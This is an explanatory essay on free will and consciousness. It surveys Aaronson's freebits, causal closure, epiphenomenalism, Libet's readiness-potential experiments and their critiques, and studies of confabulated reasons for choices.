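Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, agrees that ordinary chance does not make something free. Nobody thinks a radioactive nucleus is free because we can predict its decay only with a probability. But he argues that there is another kind of uncertainty, called Knightian after the economist Frank Knight, to which we cannot reliably assign probabilities. Almost everyone would give a probability of one half that the Dow Jones average will end in an even digit three weeks from now, but there is no comparable agreement about whether humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years.

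Aaronson calls a system free, in a deliberately narrow sense, if no physically possible technology would let anyone learn enough about it, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for its behaviour. He thinks this kind of freedom is necessary for free will but not sufficient.

He looks for such uncertainty in the initial state of the universe, which no known law fixes. A predictor might hope to find out the relevant details by examining a person's brain, but quantum mechanics could prevent this. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combined state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum evolution is linear, so the machine turns the combined state into

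α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are different unless α or β is zero, so no machine can copy every unknown qubit. This is the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the qubit first doesn't make copying possible, because the measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information.

Aaronson's "freebits" are qubits whose uncertainty goes back to the early universe. A qubit from a laser would not count, because a predictor could study the laser. Photons of the cosmic microwave background, which have travelled since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, could carry freebits. Aaronson doubts that they are the only carriers, partly because someone deep in a mine, shielded from them, would then lose her freedom.

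A freebit might affect a decision by altering an ion channel in a neuron that was about to fire, if the brain then amplified the difference. Aaronson suggests that we could regard the decision as explaining the freebit's early state. He limits this backward explanation to microscopic facts that have no other effects, which avoids the paradoxes of time travel.

A program on an ordinary digital computer would lack this freedom because anyone with access could copy its complete state and run the copy to see what it would do. If the program used a random-number generator, they could still use the copy to find the probability of each action.

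Aaronson considers an awkward case in which an intelligent program uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties. If those movements involve Knightian uncertainty, the gerbil seems to give the program freedom just by being connected to it. He replies that we could remove the gerbil and leave the program intact, whereas a brain's source of unpredictability may be inseparable from its thinking, though nobody knows whether it is.

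Aaronson remains sceptical of his own proposal and claims only that it is coherent and testable. Potter reports little evidence that single quantum events generally sway neurons, and none that decisions in mammals are generally sensitive to one neuron firing. This makes the amplification Aaronson needs less likely. The proposal also concerns prediction more than choosing. Even if someone copied the woman's brain perfectly and predicted that she would have tea, she would still have compared the drinks.

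### How good is the evidence for closure?

O'Connor's and Swinburne's views conflict with causal closure. David Papineau argues in *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) that the case for closure became strong only in the twentieth century. Descartes thought the total amount of motion was constant but its direction could change, so a mind could steer particles without adding motion. Leibniz objected that momentum, which includes direction, is also conserved. Newton's physics made room for the mind again because it allowed many kinds of force, some of which might have been vital or mental.

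In the nineteenth century, the conservation of energy limited what such forces could do but did not rule them out. Papineau thinks closure finally became hard to reject when detailed studies of nerve cells found no special forces.

The argument is inductive, and some of its evidence is coarse. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy from their food to within about 1 per cent. A force that affected only a few ion channels would have been far too small for him to detect. Moreover, energy conservation applies only to isolated systems, and a dualist will deny that the brain is isolated from the soul.

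Quantum mechanics complicates this further because closure doesn't cover events without a sufficient cause. A physicalist therefore needs the stronger claim that physical facts fix the probabilities of such events. A soul could in principle pick outcomes without changing these probabilities, but its decisions would then have the same statistics as rolls of suitably weighted dice. If it did change them, there would be an effect to detect, but testing for it would be very hard because no brain is ever in exactly the same state twice. This leaves room for O'Connor's power or Swinburne's soul, but physiologists have found no sign of either.

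### Noise in neurons and flies

Some theories require more than noise. Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that the brain uses quantum superpositions, in which a system is in a combination of states. Decoherence is the process by which interaction with the surroundings destroys the observable effects of such combinations. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that decoherence in the brain would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant neural processes take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the slowest decoherence would be ten billion times faster than the fastest of these processes.

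Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, agree that the model Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff is incompatible with decoherence, but they deny that Tegmark's calculations for specific cases rule out every quantum theory of the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. He says he designed his own theory, which describes how thoughts influence the brain, to work despite decoherence. This makes the theory consistent with Tegmark's figures, but it is not evidence that thoughts influence the brain.

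Decoherence does not make the brain deterministic either. It removes interference between possible outcomes but still leaves only probabilities for them. Aaronson accepts that the brain is not a quantum computer. His argument requires only brief microscopic effects that the brain amplifies. Neurons are noisy, but he quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knows how much of the noise is quantum and how much is the ordinary jostling of molecules.

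Experiments on fruit flies show that a nervous system can produce variable behaviour without changing input. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tethered flies and recorded their attempts to turn, in some cases with only a uniform white surface to look at. The flies still tried to turn from time to time. Their turns came in clusters within clusters, whereas simple random noise would have produced them independently of one another and at a steady average rate. This fractal pattern suggests that the brain was generating the turns. However, an unstable deterministic system can also produce such patterns, so the experiment does not show that the turns were undetermined.

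Flies also vary in simple choices. *Predictable or Not?* quotes the biologist Seymour Benzer, who put flies in a tube with a light at one end. Some ran to the light and some didn't. When he retested the two groups separately, the same percentage of each ran to the light. Fixed differences between the flies can't explain this, but small changes in their internal state or position between trials might. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) found that about 70 per cent of their flies walked into the bright arm of a T-shaped maze, and that both stable individual character and spontaneity contributed to the flies' behaviour.

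In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, Brembs (2010) rejects metaphysical free will. He concludes from research of this kind that brains evolved to combine reliable responses with some unpredictability, which helps animals evade predators and find hidden food. A deterministic process could give a fly the same advantage if the predator could not work out the fly's next turn in time.

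## Could the experience of choosing have no effects?

Nobody knows whether a fly feels anything when it turns, but the woman in the kitchen feels something as she chooses. The coffee smells good, the memory of lying awake is unpleasant, and she feels torn for a moment before settling on tea. An epiphenomenalist about experience thinks that her brain produces these feelings but that they have no effects. On this view, she would still have reached for the teapot if the same brain activity had somehow occurred without them.

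### Three claims with the same name

Philosophers and psychologists use the word "epiphenomenalism" for at least three claims:

- What it feels like to choose has no effects.
- The intentions we are conscious of do not cause our actions.
- Mental events have effects, but only because of their physical properties, and never because they are decisions, desires or feelings.

Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* distinguishes eight versions of epiphenomenalism by combining the answers to three questions. The first is whether all mental states are inert or only some. The second is whether they lack all effects or only physical ones. The third is whether they cause nothing, or cause things but not by virtue of being mental.

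Experiments, including those in which Benjamin Libet timed people's awareness of deciding, bear most directly on the claim about conscious intentions. But Mathieson points out in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion* that this claim is ambiguous. The woman's intention might cause her to reach for the tea even if being conscious of it has no effect. In 2011 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reviewed evidence that conscious thoughts cause behaviour. For example, people who plan exactly when and how they will do something are much more likely to do it, sometimes two or three times as likely. Mathieson replies that these experiments varied what people planned, not whether they were conscious of their plans. A better test would compare people who had the same intention but differed in their awareness of it. That is hard to arrange because anything that removes awareness probably changes other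 things too.

The claim about mental properties depends largely on what causation is and on whether behaviour varies with a person's decision or with the exact state of her neurons.

The claim about feelings is the hardest to test. To test whether mice have short tails because their parents' tails were short, we can cut the parents' tails and see that their offspring's tails are no shorter, which suggests that genes explain the resemblance. To test feeling torn in the same way, we would have to remove the feeling and leave every brain process unchanged. Introspection doesn't help either because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a feeling followed by an action would seem the same to us whether or not the feeling caused the action.

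Physiology provides indirect evidence. If neurons sometimes fired without a sufficient physical cause when someone felt torn, that would count against epiphenomenalism. Physiologists have found nothing like this, which counts against dualists who think feelings act on the brain, but not against materialists, who don't expect such firing.

### The frog and the sergeant

Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, argued from cases in which complicated behaviour seems to occur without consciousness. One was a frog that had lost the front part of its brain and would starve rather than feed itself. But if someone slowly turned the hand it was sitting on, the frog climbed carefully over the edge and onto the back of the hand. When someone irritated its skin, it jumped around a book between it and the light, although it otherwise seemed blind.

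His human example was a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the head. Every few weeks the man went into an abnormal state that lasted 15 to 30 hours. He still ate, smoked and dressed himself, but he did not react to pins or electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he wrote to his general to recommend himself for a medal. His doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, and the sergeant carried on writing on the next. He then appeared to read the letter over and made corrections on a sheet that was blank except for his signature.

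Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. He still concluded that people, like other animals, are "conscious automata". In his view, the feeling of willing an act is a sign of the brain state that causes the act.

These cases show at most that some complicated behaviour does not need consciousness. Consciousness could still have effects when it is present. A lift can run without an attendant, but that doesn't mean attendants never did anything. The frog and the sergeant also behaved worse than healthy frogs and men. Huxley could say that their brain damage explains this, but then his cases cannot separate the effects of consciousness from those of the brain activity that normally goes with it.

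James, in *The Automaton-Theory* (1890), adds that the argument also works backwards. Someone who thinks human intelligence depends on consciousness could conclude that the frog's spinal cord must be slightly conscious too.

### If physiology is complete

A better argument for epiphenomenalism, which doesn't depend on unusual cases, is that physical causes are enough to explain what we do. James rejected the view, but he wrote that it implies we could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning a single thought, if we knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings. Shadworth Hodgson, an earlier supporter, compared feelings to the colours on a mosaic, which contribute nothing because the stones hold one another in place.

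This argument relies on causal closure, but closure alone doesn't mean that feelings have no effects. If the woman's feeling of being torn is itself a process in her brain, it is one of the physical causes in the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism therefore presents the argument as a reason for dualists to become epiphenomenalists, not as a reason to accept dualism.

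Frank Jackson argued for dualism in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she already knew all the physical facts, there must also be non-physical facts.

David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by imagining a world physically identical to ours in which everyone is a zombie, with no experiences. If that world is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that anybody experiences anything. The woman's zombie twin has the same neurons firing in the same way, and she also takes the tea. The twin's neurons are enough to move her hand, so if closure holds in our world, the woman's neurons are enough too.

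A dualist who accepts this can reject closure, as Richard Swinburne does, or say that every deliberate movement has two sufficient causes. Otherwise she has to accept that experience has no effects. Physics describes what matter does but perhaps not what it is in itself, and Chalmers also left open the possibility that experience, or something like it, is part of that inner nature. Experience might then have a causal role without violating any physical law.

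Mathieson favours Daniel Stoljar's reply to both thought experiments, which is that we may be ignorant of some kind of physical fact relevant to experience. If so, we cannot properly imagine Mary knowing all the physical facts, or a zombie sharing all of ours. This doesn't explain experience, but it makes it less clear that dualism is the only way to make sense of it. This matters because few people hold epiphenomenalism for its own sake. *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally* (Robinson, 2003) addresses Anthony Rudd's charge that it is a "theory of last resort".

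### Why should pain go with harm?

James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), argued that consciousness probably has a use, because it evolved gradually, as useful organs do. He thought a large brain was so sensitive to slight influences that, without consciousness, it would be as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He compared its actions to throws of dice, and suggested that consciousness loads the dice in favour of the animal's interests.

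Models of evidence accumulation have since shown how noisy neurons can reach sensible decisions without outside help. Jackson also pointed out that evolution produces useless by-products. A polar bear's heavy coat slows the bear down, but the weight is an unavoidable result of the coat's warmth. Experience might similarly be a by-product of a useful kind of brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we understand why a warm coat has to be heavy, but have little idea why a useful brain has to come with experiences.

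James had another argument that is harder to answer. Burns hurt, and food is pleasant when we are hungry. If feelings have effects, natural selection can explain this, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have been less likely to survive. But if feelings do nothing, an animal that enjoyed being burned would have pulled away just as quickly. Natural selection could not have removed such animals, so the match between pain and harm looks like an enormous coincidence.

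William Robinson replies that activity in the brain's reward system makes an animal repeat or avoid whatever led to that activity. He takes "pleasure" to mean whatever feeling is produced by the activity that leads to repetition. Natural selection can match the reward system to what is good for the animal, and pleasure then accompanies those same things.

This settles what we should call the feeling, but it doesn't explain why it feels good. Suppose the laws linking brains to experience had been different, so that eating produced the feeling that burns actually produce. People would have kept eating with every outward sign of enjoyment while feeling what we call agony, and Robinson would apparently have to call it pleasure. Dualists who think feelings affect the brain have a better explanation, but only if pain makes us avoid things because of how it feels. If a separate law of nature just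 happens to connect pain with avoidance, they also have a coincidence to explain.

### Why do we talk about experiences at all?

Suppose the woman tells her brother that she felt torn between the two drinks. She speaks by moving her lips and tongue, so on the epiphenomenalist's view her feeling did not help produce her words. Her zombie twin would say the same thing. We can explain everything people say about consciousness, including their arguments that it cannot be physical, such as the one Chalmers makes in *The Conscious Mind*, without supposing that they are conscious. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement.

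Critics conclude that epiphenomenalism undermines itself. If knowing about a feeling requires the feeling to cause that knowledge, an epiphenomenalist cannot know that she has feelings. She then has no reason to believe in the feelings her theory describes.

Robinson denies that this kind of knowledge requires causation. He compares two accounts of the woman's report:

- The feeling has effects: a brain event causes the feeling, the feeling causes a second brain event, and that event causes her to say that she felt torn.
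- The feeling has no effects: the first brain event causes both the feeling and the second brain event, and the second brain event causes her to say that she felt torn.

On both accounts, she would not have made the report if the feeling had not occurred. Robinson thinks this makes the report knowledge. We sometimes know about things that have not affected us. For example, we can tell from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, although the storm did not cause the reading.

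But we trust barometers because we have checked them against storms. In 2006, Michael Pauen asked how an epiphenomenalist could check that a certain kind of brain event produces a certain kind of feeling. She would have to remember earlier feelings, but her memories depend on traces in her brain, and in her view the feelings never affected those traces. So she would have the same memories even if the feelings had been different or had never occurred.

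Alexander Staudacher replied that people can't prove they aren't brains in vats either, and we don't usually think this stops them from knowing about tables. The comparison is limited, though, because the existence of tables would explain why we seem to see them, while feelings that have no effects would not explain why we seem to remember them.

Chalmers answers the problem about knowledge by denying that experiences have to cause our beliefs about them. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that the woman's feeling is part of her belief about it. Her zombie twin's belief lacks this part, so it lacks the same justification. Even if this is right, the feeling has no effect on anything the woman says. Likewise, a dualist's experiences have no effect on what he says when he argues for dualism.

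Philosophers still disagree about this. De Brigard's *In Defence of the Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) tries to put the burden of proof back on Robinson, while Strøm-Hansen defends him in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (2021). Jackson had changed sides by 1998, because he had come to think that we know what seeing red is like because seeing red leaves a trace in memory, and so has an effect.

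Robinson's reply shows that epiphenomenalism is not contradictory, but it doesn't explain why creatures whose feelings never affected their speech would describe those feelings correctly. The epiphenomenalist has to rely on laws linking brains to experience that happen to make the descriptions true.

### If the feeling is a brain process, or an illusion

A materialist who identifies feeling torn with a brain process doesn't face this difficulty. The feeling has whatever effects the process has, which can include the woman telling her brother about it. On this view, pain goes with harm because pain is a process that evolved to make animals avoid harm, and there is no separate feeling that could have been matched to the wrong events.

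The materialist still has to explain why Mary seems to learn something, and why zombies seem possible. We also don't understand why any brain process should feel like anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this leaves the materialist in a position rather like the epiphenomenalist's, since the materialist explains behaviour by neural properties and cannot show how the felt quality contributes to it. But this may only be a gap in our understanding. Lightning could magnetise iron even when people didn't know it was an electrical discharge and so couldn't have explained how.

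Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish reject the question because they deny that experience has the private, indescribable quality that Mary supposedly discovers. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Frankish argues that introspection misrepresents certain brain processes as having such qualities. On this view, the woman really was torn, in the sense that two evaluations were competing in her brain and she was able to notice the conflict. Noticing it had effects, and there was no further quality that could have had none.

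Illusionists can also use Chalmers's paradox to support their view. If people would describe an inner quality whether or not they had one, their descriptions are poor evidence that they have one. Many philosophers reply that we cannot be wrong about this, because seeming to be in pain is being in pain. Frankish answers that the seeming consists of representations and reactions, not another feeling, but his opponents think this account leaves out the pain.

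Mathieson doesn't accept illusionism, but he agrees with Frankish that the problem comes partly from how researchers define experience. They often assign reporting, reasoning and the control of action to one kind of consciousness, and define experience as whatever remains. It is then no surprise that we cannot find anything for experience to do.

### Would choosing survive?

Many philosophers reject epiphenomenalism because they think it would rule out human agency. Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, argues that most versions of the view do not have this consequence. In his example, Hilda touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away by reflex. A moment later, her hand still hurting, she decides to run cold water on it, and does.

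Suppose the painfulness of her pain has no effects. Baysan argues that the experience of pain can still be a cause, just as a red brick can break a window even though its redness plays no part. Her other mental states can also be causes, so she still decides to cool her hand, and her decision makes her do it. Her only mistake is thinking that the painfulness was part of the reason. Baysan accepts this consequence and notes that people are often wrong about why they act.

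This is a bigger problem than he suggests, because people would be mistaken about why they do nearly everything they do for comfort or pleasure. The woman would be wrong to think that the unpleasantness of lying awake had anything to do with her avoiding coffee. But she would still have represented the two drinks, compared them and acted on the result, so she would still have chosen.

But if the woman's beliefs, desires and decisions also had no effects, her agency would be threatened, as Baysan agrees. He is less worried by the idea that mental states cause actions, but not by virtue of being mental. He concedes, though, that this idea conflicts with the standard theory that our reasons move us partly because of their content. The concession matters for choosing because, if it made no difference that a state of the woman's brain represented tea as the milder drink, her comparison of the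 drinks did not settle which one she would have.

These results fit Christian List's view that even a zombie could control its actions. James would have disagreed. In *Are We Automata?*, he argued that a drop of water cannot compare its present state with an absent one, and that any comparison needs a consciousness that holds both. He also thought that nothing is good or bad except to a conscious being. His claim about comparison looks weak now, because chess programs compare positions that are not on the board, and we can explain how without assuming that they are conscious. His claim about good and bad is harder to dismiss, but it is more about whether anything matters to the chooser than about whether she chooses.

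In *Only What Exists Can Cause* (2022), Giulio Tononi and colleagues went further than James. On their theory of consciousness, an experience is identical to the causal structure of the system that has it, and only a conscious system exists in its own right. They conclude that only conscious systems truly cause their own decisions. If they are right, experience must have effects and a zombie cannot choose. But the theory is disputed, and someone who rejects it has little reason to accept the conclusion.

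In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible only for actions whose moral significance they are aware of. He is mainly concerned with awareness as access to information. When a person is aware of a fact, many parts of her mind can use it, so she can check what she is about to do against everything she values.

Huxley's sergeant shows why this kind of awareness matters. He was perfectly honest in his normal state, but in his abnormal state he stole whatever he could and hid it skilfully. He could not see his own tobacco pouch when someone held it in front of his eyes, though he recognised it as soon as it was in his hand. He may have chosen to steal, but without access to most of what he knew and cared about. Restoring his feelings would not have helped unless it also let him use that information in his decisions.

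## Do brain experiments show that decisions come before awareness?

In 1874, nobody could measure when a healthy person became aware of deciding, so Huxley argued from a damaged frog and a wounded sergeant. About a century later, the physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to measure that moment. He started from the readiness potential, a slow rise of electrical activity over the motor areas of the brain, which Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. When someone moves without an outside cue, this rise can begin a second or more before the movement. Libet (1999) explained that on the traditional view of the will, the conscious wish to move should come before the rise, or just as it starts, so that the wish can command the brain to act. If the wish came later, he thought, we would have to reconsider free will.

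### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, tested six students, though they could use little of one student's data. Each student watched a spot of light circle a small round screen every 2.56 seconds, like a fast clock hand. She waited for one full turn, then flicked the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers asked the students to let the urge arise by itself, without planning. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

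Electrodes on her scalp recorded her brain activity. A single readiness potential is too faint to distinguish from other brain activity, so the researchers aligned 40 recordings at the moment her forearm muscle became active and averaged them.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | About 1,000 milliseconds |
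| Readiness potential begins, in series with no planning | About 550 milliseconds |
| Reported awareness of wanting to move | About 200 milliseconds |
| Reported awareness of moving | About 85 milliseconds |

In the unplanned series, the brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding, or at least before any awareness she can recall. The wish still came shortly before the movement, and Libet thought people could use the remaining time to consciously veto the movement.

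The researchers knew that clock reports might be inaccurate, so they also asked the students to time a faint pulse on the hand. On average, the students reported it about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this makes the time of the wish later and the gap longer. The last row of the table is odder, because the students reported moving before their muscles became active. Perhaps they were timing the command to move. These discrepancies are small compared with 350 milliseconds, but we can't check the reported time of an urge as we can that of a pulse.

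It is also unclear what people in these experiments are timing. In his chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes taking part in one. He didn't notice any urges to flex his wrist, so he silently said "now!" to himself just before each movement and timed that.

### Predictions from brain scans and single neurons

Later researchers looked for earlier and more specific signals. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people as they pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge. About seven seconds before a person reported deciding, the researchers could tell from patterns of activity in the frontal and parietal cortex which button the person would press. Because the scanner's signal is delayed, the activity may have begun ten seconds before the reported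 decision.

The predictions were only about 60 per cent accurate, though, and guessing would give 50. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could do about as well using only people's earlier button presses, since people are poor at behaving randomly. Mele suggests that the early brain activity reflected a slight unconscious bias towards one button. "Bias" seems a better description than "decision", because people pressed the other button about two times in five.

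In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues predicted decisions much more accurately. They recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, they could predict the coming decision on single trials with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the reported urge.

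Fried's recordings show that the averaged signal on the scalp has a counterpart in individual cells. They don't show when the person decided, because a choice can be predictable before it is made. Seth Lloyd's wife, for example, could predict his lunch before he had opened the menu and chosen. As Mele points out, the activity Fried recorded might have reflected a decision already made, or something that often leads to one, such as imagining the movement.

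### How noise can look like preparation

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposed that much of the readiness potential is a product of averaging. Brain activity drifts up and down all the time. If a movement starts whenever this activity crosses a threshold, the activity must have been rising shortly beforehand, and averaging it over many movements will show a slow rise.

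A coin-tossing machine shows how this works. It tosses a coin five times a second, all day, and counts the heads among the last five tosses. Whenever the count rises from four to five, the machine moves a lever. We then line up the records of the count at the moments the lever moved, as Libet did with his students' movements, and average them.

| Seconds before the lever moves | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
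|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average count of heads | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The count can climb from four to five only if the last five tosses were heads and the one before them was tails. So 0.6 seconds before the lever moved, the count covered the first two of those heads, the tail, and the two tosses before it. On average, one of those two earlier tosses was heads, so the average count was three. We can work out the other values in the same way.

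The average rises for a whole second before the lever moves, but nothing at the start of that second made it move, since the coin had just landed tails. The rise appears because we averaged only the seconds that ended in a movement. After a tail and four heads, the next toss is tails half the time and the lever stays still, but the average leaves out these near misses. Libet's average also left out any near misses, because his computer stored brain activity only when the muscle became active.

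Schurger and his colleagues replaced the coin with a leaky version of the running totals that psychologists use to model other decisions. Libet's students had no evidence about when to move, so the total received only the brain's own noise and a weak, steady push from knowing that they had to move at some point. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) gives the model's threshold as 0.298 in arbitrary units and the push as 0.11. Half of the total leaks away per unit of time, so the push alone would hold the total at 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22. Noise has to raise it the rest of the way to the threshold, and so determines exactly when the movement happens.

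Schurger's team chose these values to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential until 150 milliseconds before the movement.

They then tested a new prediction by interrupting people at random with a click that meant "press the button now". If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and the person should then respond faster. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow build-up resembling a readiness potential, which began well before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict when it would come. The researchers also left out the 4 per cent of trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

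On this account, the brain commits to moving when the total crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report the urge at close to the same time, so most of Libet's gap disappears.

Schurger and his colleagues admitted that they had shown only that the readiness potential could come from noise. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that the data can be explained about as well by a model whose total rises steadily, with no noise along the way. They also point out that the steady push contributes more than the noise, which agrees with the figures above, where the push brings the total almost three-quarters of the way to the threshold. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that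 brain activity became less variable from trial to trial before self-initiated actions than before instructed ones. To reproduce this, they had to make the noise in the model fall before the action, which looks more like preparation than pure chance.

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* raises a different worry. If random noise determines when the threshold is crossed, it is unclear what the conscious decision to move at that moment contributes. Perhaps it contributes very little, but by then little more than the timing was left to decide. Schurger and his colleagues give the example of someone who drinks coffee while reading a newspaper. Noise might explain why she reaches for the cup now and not half a second later, but it wouldn't explain why she made coffee.

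### Had the decision already been made?

Other experiments tested more directly whether the readiness potential marks a decision. In 2010 Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller asked people to wait for a tone before deciding whether to press a key, and to press it about half the time. Their brain activity before the tone was the same whether or not they then pressed the key, so it did not represent a decision to press.

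The experiment also gives a rough idea of how long a decision takes to reach the muscles. Muscle activity began about 150 milliseconds after the tone, so if people decided after hearing it, as Trevena and Miller had asked, the decision took less time than that to take effect. Mele argues that it is therefore implausible that Libet's students decided 550 milliseconds before moving. A defender of Libet could reply that a tone speeds people up, but would then have to explain why an unprompted decision takes so much longer to reach the muscles.

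In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people could cancel a movement after their readiness potential had begun. Players in a game earned points by pressing a pedal while a light was green and lost points if they pressed after it had turned red. The researchers trained a computer to recognise each player's readiness potential and turn the light red when it detected one. Players could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it started. The early part of the readiness potential therefore doesn't commit anyone to moving, although it could be part of a process that usually ends in movement.

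Flicking a wrist is also an unusual choice because nothing depends on when we do it. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared choices of this kind with choices that mattered. People saw the names of two charities and pressed a button for one of them. In some trials, their choice made that charity more likely to receive a real donation of $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 regardless of the choice. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was weak or absent before the ones that mattered.

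In *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, Elzein (2020) takes this to support the view that morally significant choices may involve more conscious input than arbitrary ones. That goes a little beyond the evidence. The result shows that we can't generalise from the readiness potential in Libet's task to every decision, but some other unconscious process could still have come before the charity choices.

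Even Libet's central measurement, the time between the brain activity and the conscious intention, rests on limited data. Moritz Braun and colleagues combined the results of Libet-style experiments in 2021 and found much the same order of events as Libet had. But they could use only six studies to estimate the gap, and the estimate was very uncertain.

### The readiness potential since 2025

Recent experiments have made it look less likely that the readiness potential starts with an unconscious decision, but they haven't settled what the signal is. Gavenas and colleagues had 24 people wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. Sometimes a tone sounded before they pressed it, and they then had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move.

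Earlier studies using this method had found a readiness potential before the tone when people said they had been preparing to move. Gavenas and his colleagues suspected that some of those people had been too close to moving to stop, so they separated out trials in which a participant pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone. In the remaining trials, the build-up of brain activity was the same whether or not people reported preparing. The data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When the researchers grouped the trials with quick key presses with the reports of preparation, the apparent link between the build-up and reported preparation returned.

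The researchers conclude that the early readiness potential does not reflect the start of a conscious intention. Each person reported preparing in only about 20 trials on average, so the study could have missed a small difference. The result is also weaker evidence against Libet than it may seem, because the researchers modelled his view by assuming that people would report preparing as soon as the unconscious decision had started the build-up. Libet could answer that people can't report a decision they are not yet aware of.

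There is also evidence that the signal carries information about the coming movement. In *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, the readiness potential was larger when the 28 participants bent their elbows against heavier loads. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) recorded 36 people whose button presses had results that varied in predictability. They concluded that the signal reflects a prediction of the press's result.

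Pure noise would not vary with weights or results. But these findings don't require an early decision, because people can be ready for a heavy load before deciding when to lift it. The accumulator model could even explain the effect of weight if heavier movements have a higher threshold, since the average would then have to rise further. The readiness potential may well combine real preparation with drifting activity that determines when the movement starts.

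### Giving reasons for choices we did not make

The psychologist Daniel Wegner used Libet's results as part of a broader theory. According to Feltz and colleagues, he held that our experience of causing our own actions is an illusion because we reconstruct it after the fact. People do make striking mistakes about what they have done and why.

In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a cursor together over a picture full of small objects. One person in each pair was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The other person heard words through headphones. If she heard "swan" one or five seconds before the forced stop, she rated the stop as more intended than if she heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Her sense of having intended the stop depended partly on when she had thought of the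 object.

People can also defend choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons, some of which fitted only the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

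The most famous case involves a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. He then pointed to a matching picture with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

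All three experiments show that people can sincerely give wrong explanations for their actions, but none shows that the actions had no mental causes. The patient pointed to the shovel because it went with snow. That was a good reason, but the half of his brain that did the talking didn't have access to it. The man who liked earrings had presumably preferred the first woman because of something about her face, even if he couldn't say what.

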